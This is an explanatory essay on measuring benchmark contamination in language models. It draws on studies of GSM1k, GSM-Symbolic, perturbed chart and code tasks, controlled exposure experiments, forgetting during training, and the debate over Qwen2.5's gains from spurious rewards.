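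The new problems were checked unusually carefully to see whether they were as hard as those in GSM8K. People who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set may even be slightly easier. Two language models from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because such old models probably solved few problems of either kind.

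The largest drops on the new problems were about 8 points. Chance can easily produce a difference of 3 points between sets of this size, but not one of 8. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had some skill, though. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

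Memorization probably explains part of these gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But the Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their public training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Developers can also create a gap without the model having seen any test question, by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K.

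A small gap doesn't prove that the training data were clean, either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose gap was small. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone, so Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that its training data included GSM8K questions but that it could solve such problems without having memorized them.

GSM1k is less useful for testing current models. Its creators promised to publish it by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The best models also scored over 95% on GSM8K in 2024, which leaves little room for a gap between their scores on the two benchmarks.

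### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They marked the names and numbers that could change and set conditions on the numbers, such as requiring a whole-number answer. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 altered sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models.

On the originals, 21 of the models scored toward the high end of their range on the altered sets. Changing only the names had little effect on the scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. Memorized answers would produce this pattern, since changing a number usually changes the answer, while changing a name doesn't. Mirzadeh and colleagues mentioned contamination as one explanation. They also argued that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

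Part of their argument was that scores varied a lot between the altered sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone can produce differences that large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically differ by about 18 points. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues generally for checking results against basic statistics like these.

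Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty, because 50 versions of one easy question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight of the 20 models showed a significant change in this analysis.

They also found that the altered questions contain larger numbers. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers written as digits in each question. If only the number of eggs and the price appear as digits in the duck questions, the original scores log 16 + log 2, or about 1.5, and the version with 20 eggs at $3 scores about 1.8. Accounting for this difference removed the significant effect for half of the eight models. A model may simply make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers.

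The eight models also attempted the questions in four other prompt formats. Two of these asked for a short Python program, so that the computer would do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the gap was not significant in any of the other formats. Some real gaps may have gone undetected, because a difference of 2 or 3 points is hard to establish with only 100 original questions.

### Irrelevant details

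GSM-Symbolic added irrelevant details to math problems in one test. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such details, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and one small model's fell by more than 65 points.

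*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original questions with added details were not public, so the researchers had Opus 4.6 write new ones. At first, accuracy dropped almost as much as in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check whether each added detail was irrelevant. It approved only 117 of 945 questions, and on those the drop was between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

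The filter may have been too strict. It removed a question that included a price from "last month", a detail most people would probably ignore. But when Opus 4.6 checked the questions, it kept 36% of them, and the drop was again indistinguishable from zero. The large drop therefore seems to come mainly from details that a reasonable reader might think were meant to affect the answer. Someone who has never seen the kiwi question could also wonder why it mentions small kiwis, so the drop isn't good evidence of memorization even for the older models.

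### Questions about charts

Anthropic used perturbation to check a benchmark that it knew was in its training data. The benchmark, CharXiv Reasoning, consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered out the images, but when it searched the training data of Claude Mythos Preview for distinctive answers, it found that most of the question-and-answer pairs remained as text.

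Anthropic's staff then altered 100 questions or charts by hand so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a question might ask for the second-lowest line in a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorization was unlikely to have contributed much to Mythos Preview's score.

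This is good evidence against a large effect, because a model that answered mostly from memory would have given the old answers and done much worse. A small effect is harder to exclude, because the difference between two scores of about 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4 points. All three models also improved, which suggests that the altered questions were a little easier, and this could hide an equally small benefit from memory. Remembering the paper that a chart comes from may also help a model with both versions.

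Anthropic did not report a score on MMMU-Pro, another benchmark with images. Many of the benchmark's images were in the training data, mostly from textbooks and homework sites, and few of its questions have an obvious variant of equal difficulty. Altering only the charts and figures would have misrepresented the benchmark as a whole. Perturbation therefore works best on questions with a part that can be swapped, such as a number or a chart label, and these may not be the questions models are most likely to memorize.

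### Altered code

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, evaluated software agents on altered versions of the tests that come with well-known Python projects. The agent can read a project's code but not run it, and must fill in a value missing from a test, such as the number of items in a cache after several operations. A language model changed the inputs and renamed variables in each test, and the researchers ran the altered test to get the new correct value. DeepSeek-v3.1 scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% on the altered ones.

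They report that the agent solved the original but failed the altered version in 10.7% of cases, and call this the memorization rate. That figure is too low if both scores cover the same tasks. The drop in the score equals the share of tasks solved only in the original form minus the share solved only in the altered form, so the first share must be at least 12.2%. Calling all of these cases memorized is also too strong, because changed inputs can be harder to follow through the code, and an agent close to the limit of its ability may solve one version and not the other without having seen either.

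In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) removed information instead of changing it. They asked agents 528 questions about how the code works in ten SWE-bench projects, under three conditions: with no access to the project, with its code but no comments or documentation, and with the complete project. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and specificity.

| Model | No access | Code only | Complete project |
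|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Removing the documentation hardly mattered here, but the researchers had made sure the code alone was enough to answer these questions. On 100 other questions that relied on the documentation, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.86. The researchers also left the names in the code unchanged, and those names may have been the models' most useful cues. In SchrodingerRepo, renaming the code lowered scores, while rewording the issues barely did.

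Access to the code raised the average by 0.36 on the 528 questions, so the agents were not answering from memory alone. Zhang, Qu and colleagues treat the score without access, which averages 0.50, as a measure of memorization or prior knowledge. That score probably overstates how much the models know about these projects, because a third of the grade is for naming specific files and functions, and a model can earn part of it with plausible guesses. On the documentation questions, Opus 4.6 without access averaged 4.1 out of 5 for specificity but only 3.1 for accuracy. The same test on a project that none of the models had seen would show how high they can score by guessing.

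### The same change on unseen tasks

The control described earlier for a renamed Django works for any alteration. The evaluator makes the same change to tasks the model can't have seen and subtracts the drop there:

effect of memory = (old originals − old altered) − (new originals − new altered),

where each term is the model's score on that group. DeepSeek's score fell by 12.2 points when Li and colleagues altered the old tests. If the same changes lowered its score by 8 points on tests from after its training cutoff, only about 4 of the 12 points would be due to memory.

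The new tasks should come from the same projects and be about as hard, because if a model fails most of them, the alteration can turn few successes into failures. The control on newer tasks in SchrodingerRepo had this problem, with only 19 successes. Measuring a small effect also takes many tasks. If the alteration changes the outcome on a fifth of the new tasks, the drop measured on 100 of them has a standard error of more than 4 points. An evaluator would need roughly 500 to distinguish a 4-point effect from zero.

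This control prevents false positives from harder or less natural tasks, but not false negatives. If a model recognizes a reworded bug report and remembers the fix, its scores on the old originals and the old altered tasks are both too high, and subtracting one from the other hides the memorization. Comparing the old altered tasks with equally hard new altered tasks could reveal it, because remembered fixes would raise scores only on the old ones. However, the model's greater familiarity with older code could produce the same difference even if it hadn't memorized the fixes.

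## How much earlier exposure raises success

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure directly by putting some test questions into a small model's training data, keeping others out, and comparing how often the model solves each group. Altered benchmarks provide only indirect evidence of this effect.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random positions. They inserted some groups of questions 4 times and others 12, 32 or 144 times, and held out 10,000 questions. Every group had the same mix of benchmarks, so a model's score on the held-out questions estimates how it would have scored on the others without exposure.

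| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

### Seen, solved because seen, and the score

These figures make it possible to separate three quantities that are easy to confuse: how many tasks a model saw, how many it solved because it saw them, and how far its score rose. They are related by

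rise in score = share of tasks seen × (success rate on seen tasks − success rate on the same tasks without exposure).

Suppose that 200 questions of a 1,000-question benchmark leaked into the training data of the largest model:

| Copies of each leaked question | Leaked questions solved | Solved without exposure | Solved because seen | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 135 | 104 | 31 | 3.1 points |
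| 12 | 165 | 104 | 61 | 6.1 points |
| 32 | 184 | 104 | 80 | 8.0 points |
| 144 | 191 | 104 | 87 | 8.7 points |

The model saw 200 questions in every row, but the number it solved because of this ranges from 31 to 87. With four copies, an evaluator who threw out every success on a leaked question would discard 135 successes to correct for 31. Even with 144 copies, more than half of the successes on leaked questions would have happened anyway. (These are net figures. If exposure also made the model fail some questions it would otherwise have solved, it must have helped on correspondingly more.)

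### Writing out a memorized solution

An agent has to write a solution, which gives an imperfect memory many more chances to fail than a multiple-choice test, where a model only has to prefer one option to the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* using MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text and 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, reducing the web text to keep the total amount of training data constant.

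With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as models trained on no copies, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Those 100 copies total 140 million tokens, about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, they would be only about 0.001%. If the share of the training data matters more than the number of copies, a frontier model would need far more than 100 to have the same effect.

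The models' token probabilities changed with much less exposure than their scores did. One copy was enough to make nearly every model predict the reference solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited training, according to curves that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to their results. That extrapolation from five small models is shaky. Still, exposure that clearly changed the probabilities added almost nothing to the number of problems solved.

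When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to 0.04% or less at every dose they report, so the gains came entirely from recall. This dependence on exact wording may be limited to tiny models. Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained 13-billion-parameter models on reworded benchmark questions, and the models then did much better on the originals. However, those models could already solve a good part of the benchmarks before this training.

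### One success and repeated attempts

The memorized solutions were also fragile when the models sampled at random. The temperature setting controls this randomness. A model always writes its most probable next token at temperature 0, and draws each token according to the probabilities it assigns at temperature 1.

Suppose a model gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 0.99. At temperature 0 it reproduces the whole solution exactly. At temperature 1 its chance of doing so is 0.99^100, or 37%, for a solution of 100 tokens, and about 2% for one of 400. If it samples a different token, a model that can work out the problem can still recover, because many different texts lead to the right answer, but a model that has only memorized the solution can't.

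Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern. Temperatures up to about 0.56 made little difference, but going from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. They approximate the chance of reciting a solution of T tokens as

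P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1)),

where E is the uncertainty per token that never goes away, and A and α describe how much extra uncertainty there is at the start and how quickly it fades as the model writes. If E is 0.01 and A is 0, the chance falls to 2% at 400 tokens, as in the example. If E is 0, A is 0.5 and α is 1.5, the chance never falls below 37%, however long the solution, because the later tokens become almost certain. Heavy exposure can therefore produce recall that survives both long solutions and random sampling.

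A single success at temperature 0 doesn't show whether a model is reciting or reasoning, since either kind of model can succeed every time. Repeated attempts at temperature 1 are more informative. Suppose the reciting model's success rate falls from 100% to 2.5%, while the reasoning model succeeds 60% of the time. Six successes in ten attempts would then be typical of the reasoning model and practically impossible for the reciting one. The evaluator has to use the success rate rather than check whether any attempt succeeded, because the reciting model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

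This test can rule out fragile word-for-word recall, but not much else. A model that remembers which function to change and works out the rest will succeed repeatedly. Recall of short fixes is also hard to disrupt. A model with a 0.99 chance of reciting each token correctly would recite a 50-token bug fix correctly 61% of the time. A large model that makes a mistake while reciting may also have enough skill to finish the solution another way, unlike a 344-million-parameter model. The arithmetic of long recitations should hold for models of any size, but the factor of 40 probably won't.

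### Exposure that fades

The models in both studies were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now use much more text per parameter, and further training on fresh text weakens the effect of a leak. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model at twice that ratio, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the ratio, the effect was too small to detect. In another run, they inserted all the copies early, and after enough further training even 144 copies made no difference.

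They also tried this on OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Training on four copies of four benchmarks raised its scores by 17 points on average. They then continued through 13% of the remaining training, and 87% of the gain disappeared.

Part of the reason is weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every update. By step t₂, this has multiplied the direct contribution of an update made at step t₁ by

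w = (1 − γλ) × (1 − γλ) × …, with one factor for each step in between,

where γ is the learning rate at that step and λ is the strength of the decay. In the experiments, the effect of a leak faded even faster than w. Bordt and colleagues therefore estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. This is a rough guide, since early data also shape what a model learns later, and it leaves 90% of Llama's training data in which a leak could have lasted.

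Models probably forget popular bug fixes less easily than these benchmark questions. Questions spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than those concentrated near the beginning or even the end, and copies of a Django fix on many websites would also be spread evenly.

Bordt and colleagues found that all the common benchmarks they examined contain questions that are almost identical to each other, or whose text gives away the answer to another question. They filtered these out because leaving them in would have raised the scores on "never seen" questions. Close variants online can raise scores on new contest problems in the same way.

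### Later training can bring it back

A model may retain leaked test questions even after they stop raising its score. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued training four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models for 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of Python problems. These versions scored higher at first, but the gap had almost closed by the end. The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official practice problems, which don't include the test questions. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every comparison, and to 4 at most.

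Gaps of this size are barely larger than chance alone could produce. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, not counting variation between training runs. The better evidence is that the gap reopened in nearly all the models and on both benchmarks.

The kind of later training also mattered. Training on worked solutions widened the gap only on the leaked benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also widened it, by less, on GSMPlus and HumanEval, two benchmarks that had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim interpret this as a sign of more general learning. That is doubtful for GSMPlus, because it consists of edited GSM8K questions and a model could use its memory of the originals. HumanEval is better evidence, though the leaked text used the same prompt as the tests, so the models may partly have learned the format.

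Later training can have the opposite effect after heavier exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models further on MATH's practice problems. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set became worse at predicting its solutions, while predictions on problems with changed numbers improved in 14 of 17 cases. The models were learning some mathematics while losing their memory of the test. Evaluators therefore have to measure a leak's effect on the finished model, even though reinforcement learning may have made the leak harder to detect by then, as described earlier.

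### Memorizing a puzzle and learning from it

A model can memorize practice problems and still learn a skill from them. Xie and colleagues studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says B is a knave, and B says both of them are knights. Then A is a knight and B is a knave. If B instead says at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses. A model that recalls the answer to the original puzzle will get the altered one wrong.

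According to a summary by Schaeffer and colleagues, models trained on such puzzles could memorize them perfectly and still fail on slight variations, but they also got better at reasoning about the puzzles. So failure on an altered task can show that a model relied on memory for the original, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing it could use on a new task.

How much of a model's success comes from having seen a puzzle also depends on whether it is compared with a model that had no practice or one that practiced only on other puzzles. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 20% to 100% on the practice puzzles and from 20% to 50% on new ones. The trained model does 80 points better on the practice puzzles than a model with no practice. But if one of those puzzles had been left out of training, the model would still have had a 50% chance of solving it. So only 50 of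 the 80 points come from having seen that puzzle, and the other 30 come from skill.

### Qwen2.5 and the worthless rewards

A dispute about the Qwen2.5 models shows how hard it is to separate these effects when outsiders don't control the original training data. Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards a model when its final answer is correct. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced this reward with weaker ones, some of them worthless, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

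| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Training with worthless rewards, such as random or wrong ones, barely helped Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. It also helped Qwen much less on newer problems. Random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen's score by about 10 points on the 2024 AIME. On the 2025 contest, held after the models' training cutoffs, the rewards other than correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each contest has only 30 problems, so 10 points is about three problems.

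Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attributed the gains to contamination. They ran the completion test mentioned earlier, giving models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. Qwen2.5 had almost certainly seen much of MATH-500, since exact matches at this prefix length produced no false positives in Anand's audit.

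To test whether contamination explained the gains, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on them. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding the worse answers made performance collapse. This fits the contamination explanation, but long calculations with many decimals also need different abilities from competition problems, so a habit that helps with geometry may be useless for them. New competition problems would have been a better control.

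Shao and colleagues proposed that writing code is such a habit. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The model also stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recalled answers can't explain.

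Random rewards can strengthen a habit because the training method stops increasing a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion, such as 20%. A token at 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6, but a token at 0.85 never reaches it, because it would need a probability of 1.02. Random updates therefore tend to favor whatever the model was already likely to write. Without the limit, the gains no longer appeared reliably. But this mechanism would strengthen a memorized solution just as well as a habit of writing code, and the two may partly overlap, since some of Qwen's answers to incomplete problems also contained Python.

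A simpler explanation is that the starting scores were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on such training with official and standardized results, and found that most had underreported the models' scores before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen scored much lower with its official chat format than without it, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up that difference.

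Later experiments provide conflicting evidence. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen with wrong rewards made MATH-500 answers more predictable to it, but made the combined text of the problems and answers less predictable. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. They also found layers that seem to retrieve the answers. However, they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterward, which assumes much of what they wanted to show.

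However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains from random rewards in Llama models too, and argue that the limit on updates is too weak to cause these gains. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a math problem. Coin-flip rewards then raised an OLMo 2 model's score on held-out questions from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model had no real problems to recall during training, so the rewards must have brought out some more general behavior.

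*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes the cause of the Qwen gains as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and limits on updates. Contamination probably contributed, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gains, given the 15 points from a one-line prompt and the OLMo 2 result. The 54.6% measures how much of the benchmark Qwen2.5 had seen, not how much of the 21.4-point gain came from contamination. Nobody has measured that share by training the same model without MATH-500 and repeating the experiment.
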